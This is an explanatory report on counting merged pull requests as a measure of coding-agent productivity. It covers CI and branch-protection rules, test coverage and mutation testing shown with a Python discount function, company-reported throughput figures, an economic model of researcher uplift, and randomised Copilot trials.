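# Merged pull requests as a measure of coding-agent productivity, and why the count needs test coverage

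## What a merged pull request is and what tests check

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code, open to review and automated checks before the project accepts it. Merging a pull request means accepting it. People used to write nearly all pull requests. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task in many steps by editing files and running commands, now draft a large share of them. Every merge leaves a dated record, so merges are easy to count, and companies report the count as a measure of how much agents add to productivity. The count doesn't show whether any test ran the new code and compared the result with the right answer, and its value as a measure depends a good deal on whether one did.

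*Octoverse* (2026), the yearly activity report of GitHub, the biggest code-hosting platform, covers the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Agents wrote the first draft of about 110 million pull requests that September, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. Over the whole year, developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests, or 3.5 million a day. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, puts the yearly total two years earlier at 402 million.

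The 110 million figure counts pull requests that were opened, whether or not they were merged. It includes only those drafted by agents that GitHub could detect, so it is a minimum, and rough arithmetic suggests the true number may be much higher. September's agent count was about six times March's, so GitHub detected agents in about 18 million of March's roughly 108 million pull requests, which leaves about 90 million with no detected agent. The same subtraction for September leaves as many as 165 million. It seems more likely that agents helped with many of these undetected than that people opened so many more unaided within six months.

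### From branch to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to sell goods at a percentage discount. Its code is kept in a repository, which holds the files and their full history, and the version customers use comes from a branch named main. A developer, or an agent following a developer's instructions, creates a separate branch so that unfinished work doesn't affect main. The developer or agent then adds a function that computes the reduced price, saves the work as one or more commits (recorded changes), and opens a pull request to merge the branch into main.

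According to GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests*, reviewers then see the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks and the line-by-line differences. The author can mark the pull request as a draft, and nobody can merge it until that mark is removed. Outsiders can also contribute by making a copy of the repository, called a "fork", and sending a pull request from it. Open-source projects often work this way, while small teams on private projects more often share one repository.

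In many projects, opening the pull request sets off continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. A server fetches the changed code, runs only the jobs listed in the project's configuration file, and posts a pass or a fail for each. If the only job listed is a tool that checks spacing and punctuation, a pass means only that the discount function's spacing and punctuation are in order.

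A colleague may meanwhile review the code changes and comment, ask for revisions or approve. Then someone merges the pull request, or the platform merges it automatically once the project's conditions are met, and the discount function becomes part of main. A merge can also close a linked issue, the written request or bug report that prompted the work, according to GitHub's *Merging a pull request*. If nobody wants the change, someone closes the pull request without merging it, and it isn't counted.

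### Who may merge, and under what rules

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five levels of access (read, triage, write, maintain and admin), and anyone with write access or above can merge a pull request. They can also merge their own pull requests, which is called a self-merge, unless the project has a rule against it.

GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions administrators can set for merging a pull request: a set number of approvals, approval from the designated owner of the affected files, fresh approval after any new commit, resolution of every review comment, and success in named automated checks. A busy project can add a merge queue, which tests each change against the latest version of the main branch and the changes ahead of it. All of these are optional. Where a project requires no checks, anyone with write access can merge at any time.

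The rules also have gaps when they are on. Administrators are exempt by default. A required check that the server skipped counts as a success. Any person or program with write access can set a check's status, unless the project has tied that check to one app.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) documents the merge rule at a fintech startup where agents did much of the work. Merging into main required one approval from an account other than the author's and a pass in one check, named "test". That check ran the test suite, which made the rule much stronger than many. But the startup's other CI jobs were not required, and one of them, a set of database security tests, ran only after the merge. The rule covered only two branches, main and production. Agents often built a change as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each targets the branch of the one before, and the rule did not apply to merges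 into those intermediate branches. A raw count of merged pull requests does not distinguish these merges from the ones the rule covered.

Many projects have no required checks before a merge. Hegewald and Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, ran an automated security scanner over 3,248 repositories of scientific software, most of which had passed a journal's peer review. Of these, 69.6% scored zero on branch protection, and only 15.1% required at least one approval before a merge. Such protection is harder to maintain in scientific software, since many of these projects have few maintainers and 63.5% were archived or inactive. Among more popular projects, *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (2023) found GitHub's built-in automation enabled in 37% of about 173,000 repositories. Some of the others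 would have used an outside CI service, so fewer than 63% had no automation.

Automated checks seem more common on recent agent-written pull requests, but many of these checks don't run tests. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 15,442 public pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of these, 85% had some automated check, but only 58% had one that ran tests or a build. Among those with checks, 19% had at least one failure. Developers merged about 95% of the pull requests within a week, so they must have merged roughly one in ten with a failed check on record.

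### What a merge might show

Someone who sees only that the shop merged its discount function could infer that the function works, that somebody judged it acceptable, or that somebody needed it. These inferences are easy to confuse, but often one is true and another is false. A reviewer may approve a function that rounds prices the wrong way, or a flawless function may go into main after the shop has given up on discounts.

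Evidence that code works comes from testing or using it. A merge adds no evidence beyond any checks the project required and anything the reviewer tried out.

A merge guarantees only that an account with write access accepted the change. That decision may have involved very little judgement. In a closer look at 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A quick self-merge can still follow a careful reading, because the developer may have gone through the agent's work before opening the pull request, but it does not provide a second opinion.

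How common review is depends on whether one counts pull requests or projects. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.38% had no recorded review, 22.6% were reviewed only by other agents, and 15.9% had visible human participation in the review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) instead calculated a rate for each project and found that the median project merges almost nothing unreviewed, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Both findings can be true, because a modest number of prolific projects that skip review can dominate a pooled count while the typical project still reviews its pull requests. The pooled figure is the relevant one for anyone adding up merges across a platform, since those projects supply so many of the merges.

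Even when someone other than the contributor reviews a pull request, the decision to merge it depends on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's earlier involvement with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

Need is the hardest of the three to infer from a merge. A linked issue helps because it means someone asked for the work. But about two thirds of the pull requests in Hua's main comparison were in a repository owned by the pull request's author, who decides what to build, whether it is good enough and when to merge it.

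A merge still has some value as evidence. Hua calls it the best public signal of whether a developer decided that the code was good enough to keep, and it is hard to name a better one that exists for millions of changes. An agent can open a pull request with almost no effort, but merging it at least commits somebody to having the code in the project.

### Why productivity needs a proxy

Productivity is useful output per unit of input. A factory can divide the number of identical widgets it makes by hours worked, but software has no comparable unit to count. The textbook chapter *Defining Productivity* points out that a ten-line repair may be worth more than a thousand-line feature. The effects of a design decision may also not show for months. Much of the work produces no code. In a two-week field study described in the chapter, 20 developers spent about a quarter of their working day coding.

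Productivity is hard to measure directly, so anyone who wants a number has to use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and stands in for it. A proxy is good to the extent that it changes when the thing it stands for changes, a property researchers call construct validity. Lines of code are a poor proxy for productivity. Apple counted them in the early 1980s, until the programmer Bill Atkinson reported a total of minus 2,000 after replacing a long algorithm with a shorter and faster one.

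Merged pull requests avoid that particular absurdity, since a deletion counts as a merge like any other. What they leave out becomes plain if one splits productivity into two factors:

useful output per hour = merged pull requests per hour × useful output per merged pull request

A merge count measures the number of changes and assumes that their average value stays constant. If a developer goes from four merges a week to eight with an agent's help, and the average change is worth as much as before, useful output has doubled. If the agent has only split the same work into pieces half the size, useful output hasn't changed. If the new changes are as large as the old ones but more of them are broken, which tests can help detect, useful output has less than doubled and may even have fallen once somebody has to repair them.

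### What tests check

A test is a small program that runs part of the project's code and checks the result with an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if the actual result differs from the expected one. Tests stay in the repository after the merge and run again on later pull requests to catch regressions, which are faults that a new change introduces into behaviour that used to work.

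Here is the shop's discount function in Python. It caps the discount at 100% so that the price can't fall below zero.

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    if percent > 100:
        percent = 100
    return price - price * percent / 100
```

The pull request comes with a test:

```python
def test_discounted():
    discounted(80, 25)
    discounted(80, 150)
```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that run during the tests. The function body has three such lines. The call with 25% runs two of them, the condition and the return line. The call with 150% also runs the line that applies the cap, so coverage reaches 100%. But the test contains no assertion, so it would fail if the function crashed but not if it returned the wrong price. If the minus sign in the last line were changed to a plus, the shop would charge 100 for an article that should cost 60, and the test would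 still pass in CI with 100% coverage.

Now add the expected answers:

```python
def test_discounted():
    assert discounted(80, 25) == 60
    assert discounted(80, 150) == 0
```

Coverage is unchanged because the same lines run. But with the plus sign, the function returns 100 instead of the expected 60, so the test fails. A project that requires the check to pass then blocks the merge.

Planting a fault to see whether the tests fail is the whole idea of mutation testing. A tool makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests against each altered version, or mutant. The score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Four mutants of the discount function give these results:

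| Planted change | 25% off 80 | 150% off 80 | Test without assertions | Test with assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus becomes plus | 100 | 160 | passes | fails |
| Cap sets the discount to 0 instead of 100 | 60 | 80 | passes | fails |
| Cap applies above 200 instead of above 100 | 60 | −40 | passes | fails |
| "Greater than 100" becomes "100 or more" | 60 | 0 | passes | passes |

The change in the bottom row is harmless. At exactly 100%, the altered code replaces 100 with 100, so no test can tell the two versions apart. Mutants like this are a recurring problem because someone has to recognise them and leave them out of the score. With this one excluded, the bare test scores zero out of three and the test with assertions scores three out of three, although their line coverage is identical.

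Even when a test has an assertion, the assertion may be too weak to catch a fault. If the author had tested only a discount of 0%, the price would be 80 with either the minus sign or the plus sign, and the test would pass despite the planted fault.

Coverage of the whole project is nearly useless for judging a single pull request. Suppose the shop's code has 10,000 executable lines and the tests run 8,000 of them, which is 80%. A pull request then adds 40 executable lines that no test runs. Project coverage falls only to 79.7%, a drop few people would notice. Diff coverage, which is line coverage computed only over the lines a change adds, is 0%, which shows that the merge brought in untested code.

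All of these measures examine only the code that somebody wrote. Given a discount of minus 25%, the discount function returns 100, which is more than the original price. No line handles negative percentages, so coverage has no untested line to report and mutation testing has nothing to alter. If the pull request is reviewed, a reviewer who knows the shop might notice the omission.

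## How companies count merged pull requests and what they report

Companies report merges in two main forms. Merged-PR throughput is the number of pull requests merged per developer in a fixed period, and merge rate is the share of pull requests that end in a merge:

throughput = pull requests merged ÷ (active developers × length of the period)

merge rate = pull requests merged ÷ pull requests in the chosen denominator

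Throughput and merge rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer used to open five pull requests a week and merge them all, and now has agents open twenty and merges ten. Throughput has doubled, while the merge rate has fallen from 100% to 50%. That fall may not matter, because some agent work is never meant to be merged. Swarmia's *Cloud agents*, which documents the company's own measurement software, notes that teams sometimes ask an agent to sketch a design or answer a question in code, planning to throw the result away. A developer who gives each task to three agents and keeps only the best attempt can't have a merge rate above a third, even if every task succeeds.

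### Drafts, open pull requests and bots

Take a log of 200 pull requests that agents opened in one month. Sixty are still drafts. Of the 140 that are ready for review, developers have merged 110, closed 10 without merging and left 20 open. The merge rate depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Calculation | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything opened | 110 ÷ 200 | 55% |
| Everything ready for review | 110 ÷ 140 | 79% |
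| Everything merged or closed | 110 ÷ 120 | 92% |

Leaving out drafts makes sense if a draft is unfinished work that nobody has yet proposed to merge. But some agents may open every pull request as a draft, which developers mark as ready only after they have read and liked it. In that case, the sixty drafts include attempts that developers read and gave up on, and a rate that excludes them misses many of the agents' failures.

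If developers merge all 20 open pull requests, the merge rate among the ready ones will be 93%, and if they merge none, it will stay at 79%. Reporting 92% today assumes that developers will merge the open ones at about the same rate as those already decided. That's optimistic if developers merge the good changes within an hour and leave the doubtful ones open. The best fix is to give every pull request the same time, say 30 days from opening, and count only those merged by then as merged.

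Bots complicate both measures. Simple programs were opening pull requests to update library versions long before coding agents existed, and a company that counts these credits its developers with work they didn't do. The measurement vendor Software.com excludes them from the metric it describes in *Pull Requests Merged per Developer*. It also excludes back merges, which copy changes from one branch back to another, and releases, which move finished work to the branch customers use, because counting these could count one change two or three times. Excluding bots was easy when they did only routine chores. It is harder with coding agents, because an agent may update a library at a developer's request, and its pull request may look like any other.

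### Who counts as a developer

Software.com divides the number of merged pull requests by the number of people who created at least one pull request in the last 90 days. Suppose a company has 100 such people, 60 of them are active in a particular week, and the company merges 150 pull requests that week. Its throughput is 1.5 pull requests per developer by Software.com's method, but would be 2.5 if only that week's active developers were counted.

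AI can also change the denominator. Reock (2026), in *AI-assisted engineering*, a report from the developer-analytics company DX, found that nearly 75% of designers and product managers now use AI coding tools, up from close to 60% a quarter earlier. When a designer merges a first small fix, the company benefits, but its average per developer falls because the designer is now included in the denominator with only one merge.

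On its dashboard for Claude Code customers, Anthropic divides the total pull requests merged each day by the number of active users that day. The definition doesn't limit the total to pull requests by those users. If the total includes everyone's pull requests, the ratio is misleading while more people are starting to use the tool. A company that merges 100 pull requests a day would see the figure fall from 4 to 2 as its active users rose from 25 to 50, even if nobody's output changed.

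### How companies detect agent work

To report what agents contributed, a company also has to know which pull requests they wrote. Git, which records the changes, stores an author name for each commit, but that name is whatever the person or program has set.

Agent pull requests are easiest to count when the agent runs in the cloud under its own account. Swarmia treats a pull request as agent work if a known agent is the author of the pull request or of its first commit. It credits the pull request to the person who started the agent. To find that person, it looks for a human co-author on the first two commits and, if there is none, for the first person the agent assigned to the pull request. If it finds nobody, the pull request stays with the bot account and isn't counted in team figures unless somebody has made the bot a team member. A team's reported throughput can therefore depend on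 whether its agents fill in a co-author line.

An agent running on a developer's laptop usually commits under the developer's name. Swarmia classes this work as AI-assisted rather than agent work, reasoning that the developer reviews it before opening the pull request. Many developers do review it, but an agent on a laptop can write a whole change, just as one in the cloud can.

A co-author line appears at the end of a commit message. Typo's *AI Coding Impact* describes how GitHub Copilot adds one when a developer accepts its suggestions, and how teams can also mark such work in the pull request's title or with a label. The line is good evidence that a tool took part, but it doesn't show how much the tool wrote, and a developer can delete it. Branch names are weaker evidence. Some agents start them with a prefix such as "codex/" or "copilot/", but anyone can type or change a branch name.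 The public tracker Amplifying treats output from an agent's own bot account as an exact count and output identified only by declared attribution as an estimate. It infers its count for the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from public signals, and about 86% of the pull requests it finds that way are merged.

Anthropic's dashboard compares merged code with the logs of Claude Code sessions. When somebody merges a pull request, the dashboard looks for sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It then matches the added lines against what Claude Code produced, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization. It skips lock files, build output and other generated files, and it doesn't credit Claude Code with code that a developer has rewritten by more than 20%.

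Anthropic calls the resulting numbers deliberately conservative. That is fair for the count of lines but not for the count of pull requests, because one matched line is enough for a pull request to count as written "with" Claude Code. A developer who writes 500 lines by hand and accepts one from the agent adds as much to the pull request count as a developer who accepts all 501. The matching also ignores which branch a pull request targets, so merges into the intermediate branches of a stack can count.

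### What companies have reported

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that pull requests merged per engineer per day had risen 67% inside the company as its use of Claude Code grew. Anthropic concedes that pull requests are an incomplete measure of developer velocity, but calls them "a close proxy for what engineering teams care about", meaning features shipped, bugs fixed and users pleased. The announcement gives no data for that claim and no dates for the rise. According to O'Reilly, the engineering staff was also growing at the time. New hires often merge less while they learn the code, which would make 67% an understatement, but a larger staff may also have taken on different work.

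OpenAI had published a very similar number three months earlier, in *Codex is now generally available* (2025). The company wrote that nearly all its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and that "they merge 70% more pull requests each week". It didn't give the baseline for the 70%. The figure can naturally be read as comparing engineers with themselves before they adopted Codex, but others have retold it as a comparison between colleagues. LeadDev's *Measuring engineering productivity is harder than ever* (2026), citing Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's API platform, reports that heavy Codex users open about 70% more pull requests than engineers who don't rely on it. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives 72% more than staff who don't use AI, and adds that 92% of technical staff use Codex daily. If so, the comparison group is at most 8% of technical staff, and people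 who avoid the tool at the company that makes it probably do unusual jobs.

OpenAI has since reported a far larger jump from Symphony, software that passes tasks from an issue tracker to Codex agents. Some teams saw landed pull requests rise 500%, or sixfold, in their first three weeks with it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. The figure covers only some teams, and they may have been clearing a backlog during such a short period.

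DX's figures are much lower. Reock puts the rise in throughput at 10–15% between November 2024 and February 2026. An early version of DX's later *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* gave 9.97%, which DX updated to 7.76%. The sample came from more than 400 companies, whose use of AI tools rose by 65% on average over the period. Most of them gained between 5% and 15%, according to DX's *AI productivity gains*.

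Pull requests changed more in size than in number. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) followed one group of companies from July 2025 to June 2026 and found that their median pull request grew 64%, from 44 lines to 72. Developers at these companies estimated that AI wrote 51.9% of their code by the second quarter of 2026, compared with 27.4% in DX's report for the first quarter. DX attributes the larger pull requests to AI code being wordy, though some of the growth could also come from agents doing more work in each pull request.

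In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), Will Larson describes personally merging 115 pull requests in the week of 9 November at Imprint, a fintech company. Moving the window by a few days gives his best seven-day total, 170, which is almost 50% higher. He admits that choosing this window inflates the figure slightly. Agents on the company's cloud system wrote 153 of the 170, and Larson used an agent on his laptop to write the other 17, which needed more careful design. About 150 of the 170 went into production automatically, though not all reached users, because Imprint can deploy code and switch the feature on later. The other 20 or so were internal tools and instructions for agents.

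The largest company figure comes from June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 but began to climb in 2025, so eight times the 2021–2025 average would be a larger increase than eight times the 2024 level.

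Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the chart's definition of an active contributor: "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Someone who merged a single change eleven months ago therefore counts as much as someone who merges every day. Kwa also reads the 8× as a ratio of averages, each being total code divided by the number of contributors, so the median engineer may not merge eight times as much.

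Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the 8× figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward staff for lines written. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

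### Why the figures differ

| Source | Reported change | What was counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | +70% | Merged pull requests per engineer per week | Not stated |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | +67% | Merged pull requests per engineer per day | A time of lower Claude Code use |
| DX, to February 2026 | +8% (median) | Pull-request throughput | The same companies in November 2024 |
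| Anthropic, June 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day | 2024 |
| Larson, November 2026 | 115 in a week | One person's merged pull requests | 5–10 a week earlier on |

Part of the gap comes from counting lines in some cases and merges in others. When pull requests get larger, the number of lines rises faster than the number of merges. At DX's companies, 8% more pull requests, each 64% larger, would make about 77% more lines. This estimate is rough, because the two periods overlap by only eight months and multiplying medians doesn't give an exact result. Pull requests seem to have grown at Anthropic too, where lines per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025, according to Kwa. If the 67% rise in merges covers about the same months, the average pull request had grown by about half.

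The choice of comparison matters at least as much. In Reock's data, developers who use AI daily merge a median of 2.4 pull requests a week and non-users merge 1.5, a gap of 60%. Reock's company, DX, found a rise of only about 8% when it followed firms over time. The gap between users and non-users includes the effect of whatever led some people to take up the tool, such as having a job with a lot of coding in it. Reock gives the example of Tabnine, a coding assistant whose users merge few pull requests, probably because it is common in large enterprises, where everything takes longer. So if OpenAI's 70% is a gap between colleagues, it is close to what DX sees in ordinary companies and needn't mean that Codex raised anyone's output by 70%.

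Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* matches repositories that adopted its coding agent, Rovo Dev, with similar ones that didn't. Adopters merged 19% more pull requests a month. Atlassian, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell the agents behind their figures, but Atlassian's comparison is the most careful of the three.

The companies themselves also differ. DX staff wrote in LeadDev that coding takes about 16% of an engineer's time. If AI made coding instantaneous but every pull request still needed as much meeting, planning and reviewing, an engineer could complete at most 1 ÷ 0.84 = 1.19 times as many, a gain of 19%. Most of DX's companies gained less than that. To gain 67%, Anthropic's engineers must have either spent more of their time coding to begin with or cut the other work that goes with each merge. Larson cut the other work. Each time his count stalled,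 he looked for the cause: first a shortage of well-described tasks, then poor pull requests, then slow approvals, and finally a lack of straightforward work to hand out.

DX's data also stop at February 2026. Kwa reads Anthropic's chart as showing that lines per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, so DX's data end during the steepest part of Anthropic's rise. A study of the same companies today might well find a larger gain, though ordinary firms are unlikely to have caught up with a company that builds the models.

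### The case for the count

DX's staff call pull-request throughput "the best, though imperfect, proxy". A good practical argument for using it is that repositories already hold years of merge records from before coding agents existed, so a company can compare this month with the same month in 2023 without having planned a study. It is too late to ask developers how productive they felt then. The count also doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how much faster AI has made them.

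The count works best when a team compares itself with its own recent past. Two companies may split their work differently, and a merge in a bank's payment system isn't worth the same as a merge in a hobby project. Within one team over a few months, the rules for merging and the kind of work are more likely to stay the same. It is then at least reasonable to assume that the average merge keeps its value, although agents make this less certain by changing what a typical pull request contains. DX found that the median pull request grew, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had raised their counts mainly by splitting work into smaller pieces. To allow for such changes, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each merged pull request in OpenAI's Codex repository would have taken a person. It treats the result as only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would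 have built less or built differently.

In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, Simon Willison (2026) defends even line counts as a measure of productivity. He argues that before agents, 200 lines of working, debugged production code was an incredibly good day, and 50 or 60 was more usual. An engineer who now produces a thousand has therefore improved a great deal, provided the code is just as maintainable and well tested. If a company reports throughput without saying how much of the new code its tests cover, readers can't judge whether it meets that condition. Dropbox comes closer to giving readers what they need. LeadDev reports that Dropbox's regular AI users ship 20% more pull requests, and that the company gives this number only alongside its change failure rate (the share of changes that cause trouble in production), which fell.

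A rising count of merged pull requests is weaker evidence of productivity when developers have a reason to raise the number for its own sake. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company where developers had such a reason, because the chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026, Kwa published a model of how much more research Anthropic's staff might be getting done if they merge eight times as much code. It starts from a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of other work O, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

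Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI gives no help with the other work, so O stays the same, and that a new line of code is as good and as concise as an old one. If code output grows by a factor M, research output then grows by

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

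Kwa calls U the researcher uplift. A value of 2.83 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

An obvious objection is that code and other work may be complements, like left and right shoes. Eight times as many left shoes are of little use to someone with the same number of right ones. To allow for this, Kwa moves to a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. At σ = 1 it reduces to Cobb-Douglas, below 1 the two are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. For each σ, Kwa works out how much faster AI must have made coding for researchers to end up with exactly eight times the code:

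| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, extra code soon loses its value, and sensible researchers shift their time to other work. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would also have freed a lot of time for everything else. If they are substitutes, researchers shift much of their time into coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold output.

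At σ = 0, code and researchers' other work are useful only in fixed proportions, so an eightfold rise in code is impossible. Researchers used to spend half their time coding, so even if coding took no time, they could at most double their other work and would have no use for more than double the code. Kwa also rules out values of σ much below 0.5, because he doubts that AI made coding more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

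This stability is partly luck, because the first-order effect of σ on the estimate vanishes when M equals e², about 7.4, which is close to the value used, 8. The choice of β matters much more. The uplift is exactly 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and 1.7 if they spent a quarter, the share in the two-week field study of 20 developers. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary β.

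AI probably also speeds up some code more than other code. Kwa models a case where important code gets a much smaller boost than low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times faster to write and important code only 2.8 times, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he finds plausible.

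#### Wordy code and barely useful code

The assumption that new lines are as concise as old ones is probably false. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, developers added more lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83 times as many, though he calls it sketchy. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

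Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and he hasn't noticed newer models writing much wordier code than earlier ones. So most of the increase from 2.5 to 8 should be real. Even if the first 2.5-fold increase came entirely from wordier code, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, for an uplift of about 1.8. This reasoning fails if engineers have stopped reading the code, because then nobody would notice it getting longer.

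Researchers may also be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He argues that such work must have some value. Suppose AI lets a researcher do in one hour what used to take 25. A researcher who chooses to spend the hour this way must value the result at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding by hand, so the work is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary coding for each hour it used to take.

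That argument and the rest of the model depend on researchers spending their time sensibly, an assumption Kwa calls somewhat dubious. Some people may write more code just because directing agents can be fun.

#### Output or speed-up

Despite these problems, Kwa would rather estimate uplift from how much code people produce than from how much faster they say they code. Suppose a survey correctly found that coding had become eight times faster per hour. With β at 0.5, the uplift would be 2.2 if σ were 0.5 and 4.5 if σ were 2. If code output had instead grown eightfold, the uplift would be 2.75 and 2.91 respectively. Output is more informative because it also reflects how people have reallocated their time, which depends on how much they value extra code. The argument also applies to merged pull requests, as long as each still contains about as much useful work as before.

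Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace of AI progress. The two needn't conflict, since progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, to convert an uplift of 2.83 into research that moves 1.77 times as fast.

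Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of a single metric. Rush also worries more about whom the average includes. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". Under Kwa's simple formula, a 2.5-fold increase would mean an uplift of about 1.6 times.

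## Randomised trials that count pull requests or time tasks

Anthropic reports that its engineers merge 67% more pull requests, but nobody can tell from that figure how much of the rise would have happened without Claude Code. Comparing users with non-users doesn't settle this either, because the two groups may have different jobs. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) point out that even a single engineer's weeks of heaviest use may just be busy weeks, when they get more of everything done. The study corrects for this by comparing weeks with equal coding time, but the correction works only if it accounts for everything else that matters.

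In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the tool, or which tasks people may use it on. Differences between the groups in skill, motivation and workload are then due to chance, and tend to be smaller in larger trials. Random assignment can therefore show that AI caused a rise in merges, but not that each merge still contains as much useful work, because AI may have changed that too.

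### Copilot at three large companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials from 2022 and 2023 in which companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot. The main outcome was the number of completed pull requests. Copilot was then a code-completion tool that suggested code as a developer typed. It couldn't take on a task and open a pull request, so the results don't measure what today's agents add.

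Microsoft offered Copilot by email to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture offered it, along with a training session, to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, gave it to all 3,054 of its developers in random order within about six weeks.

Many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's chosen group signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders the following February to raise the share to 42.5%. By April, developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. A plain comparison of the two groups would therefore understate what Copilot did for the people who used it. Cui and colleagues correct for this with a method that, in its simplest form, is a division:

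effect on users = difference in pull requests between the groups ÷ difference in the share using Copilot

If the group with access completed 5% more pull requests and its share of users was 20 percentage points higher, the effect on users would be 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%. This assumes that the offer made no difference to people who never tried Copilot. The division also magnifies any chance difference between the groups, fivefold in this example, so Cui and colleagues give more weight to periods when the gap in use was wide.

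| Company | Pull requests | Commits | Builds | Build success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% (13) | +18% (11) | +23% (14) | −1% (4) |
| Accenture | +18% (19) | −4% (22) | +92% (27) | −17% (7) |
| Unnamed company | +54% (43) | no data | no data | no data |
| Combined | +26% (10) | +14% (10) | +38% (13) | −6% (4) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two of them on either side of the estimate. The combined rise in pull requests is 26.08% before rounding, and its interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's estimate gets roughly 64% of the weight in that average because it is the most precise. Microsoft's developers had completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27% rise means about one extra pull request per developer every four weeks.

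The interval is wide, even with nearly 5,000 developers, partly because pull requests are unevenly spread. Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks on record, while one developer had 892 in a single week, presumably by using a script.

Accenture also abandoned a second trial after a layoff hit 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess which participants had used Copilot, and estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined rise to 21%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024) registered the trials only after they had ended, so the registration can't show that anyone chose pull requests as a main outcome before seeing the data.

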